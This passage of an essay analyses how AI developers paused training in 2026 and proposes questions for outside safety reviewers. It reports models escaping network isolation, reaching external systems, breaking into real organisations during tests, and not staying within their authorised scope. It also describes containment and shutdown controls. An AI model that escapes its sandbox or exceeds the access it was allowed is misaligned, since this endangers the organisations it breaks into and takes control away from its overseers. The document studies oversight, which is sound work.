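|---|---|---|
| 20 July (disclosed) | OpenAI had paused access to a long-running model | Failures during internal use |
| 7 August | OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra | A preset threshold, weeks after an incident |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run | An incident |
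| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Probably incidents |
| 20 September | OpenAI began an 11-day halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher internal standard, without an incident |

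OpenAI's handling of Astra comes closest to a developer acting on a preset threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold in cybersecurity, and paused internal work that did not meet its strengthened controls. A developer with a buffer should act like this, while the result is still uncertain. But OpenAI had not said how far below the dangerous level it had set its threshold. It also already knew about the Hugging Face attack, and might have been less cautious otherwise.

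eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber tests, after which the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions. This incident caused the wider pause more directly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

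Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The timing and the choice of what to halt suggest that those incidents were the reason.

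OpenAI paused again after another containment failure. On 20 September, a research model got past network isolation during training and gained limited internet access, IT之家 reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. At a growth rate of 9x a year, effective compute would have risen by only about 7% in that time, so the pause was useful mainly for repairing the safeguards.

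OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These tests measured how the model tended to behave, not how close the safeguards were to failing.

Anthropic's latest delay is the clearest case of a company acting without an incident to prompt it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted a "higher standard of safety". Mathur adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was moving over 100 more employees to safety projects.

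The commitments to delay in Anthropic's policy do not seem to have required this delay. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to show. No published buffer required the delay either, so outsiders can't check whether six weeks was enough. In the 9x example, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks. The delay may not remove all of that growth. If algorithms keep improving at threefold a year while the company waits, a model that starts training in January will have about 1.14 times the effective compute of one that started in November with the same hardware. The delay therefore helps only if Anthropic strengthens its safeguards by more than enough to offset that increase.

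None of these seven actions followed from a stated distance to the breaking point. Buffers may still have worked in other cases, because a company that strengthened its safeguards in time would have had no pause to announce. But most of the seven actions came after a safeguard had failed. There may also have been many other failures that did not lead to a pause. ITPro reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

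OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers held themselves to comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on capability limits in advance and demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass one. For the first limit, the company suggests criteria based on how well people can monitor the model. It leaves open who would enforce the limits. Amodei's proposals, published hours earlier, would let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

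### Safety reviews between stages

In November OpenAI described a more regular process, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The reviews are sensibly placed because each move changes what the model can access. During research the model has no live internet connection. Once it enters internal use, staff can give it access to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. A model that was well below the point where control measures fail during research may therefore be above it in internal use.

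Reviews between stages do not catch growth within a stage, and a model can improve greatly during a single training run. In September, OpenAI therefore also proposed preparing structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company accepts that this slows its releases.

Some responses now happen without a prior review. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that OpenAI automatically stops work if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not have to build its own.

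These measures limit the damage after a safeguard has failed, but they do not provide a buffer. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. A faster switch would not have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not recognised how serious the early warnings were.

### Questions for an outside reviewer

OpenAI's four outside evaluators can now examine part of this process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

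Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

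Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms matter most when a reviewer wants to know whether someone overrode a warning, because the documents may not record the override.

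A reviewer can begin with six questions:

1. Does the developer state the size of the buffer? A range is acceptable, but "sufficiently far" is not a size.
2. What unit does it use? If it states the buffer in effective compute and tests the model on task length, it should explain the conversion.
3. Which test does the figure come from? The answer should give the date, the model, the number of attempts, and the monitor and tools in use.
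4. Which errors does the buffer cover? The developer should account separately for growth between tests, growth during testing and response, poor elicitation, mistakes in the breaking point, and sudden jumps.
5. What happens automatically when the buffer is gone? An automatic halt to training qualifies, but a promise to consider one does not.
6. Who may waive that consequence? At OpenAI, for example, leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. The reviewer should ask to see every past waiver, the reason for it, and what the people who approved it would have lost from a pause.
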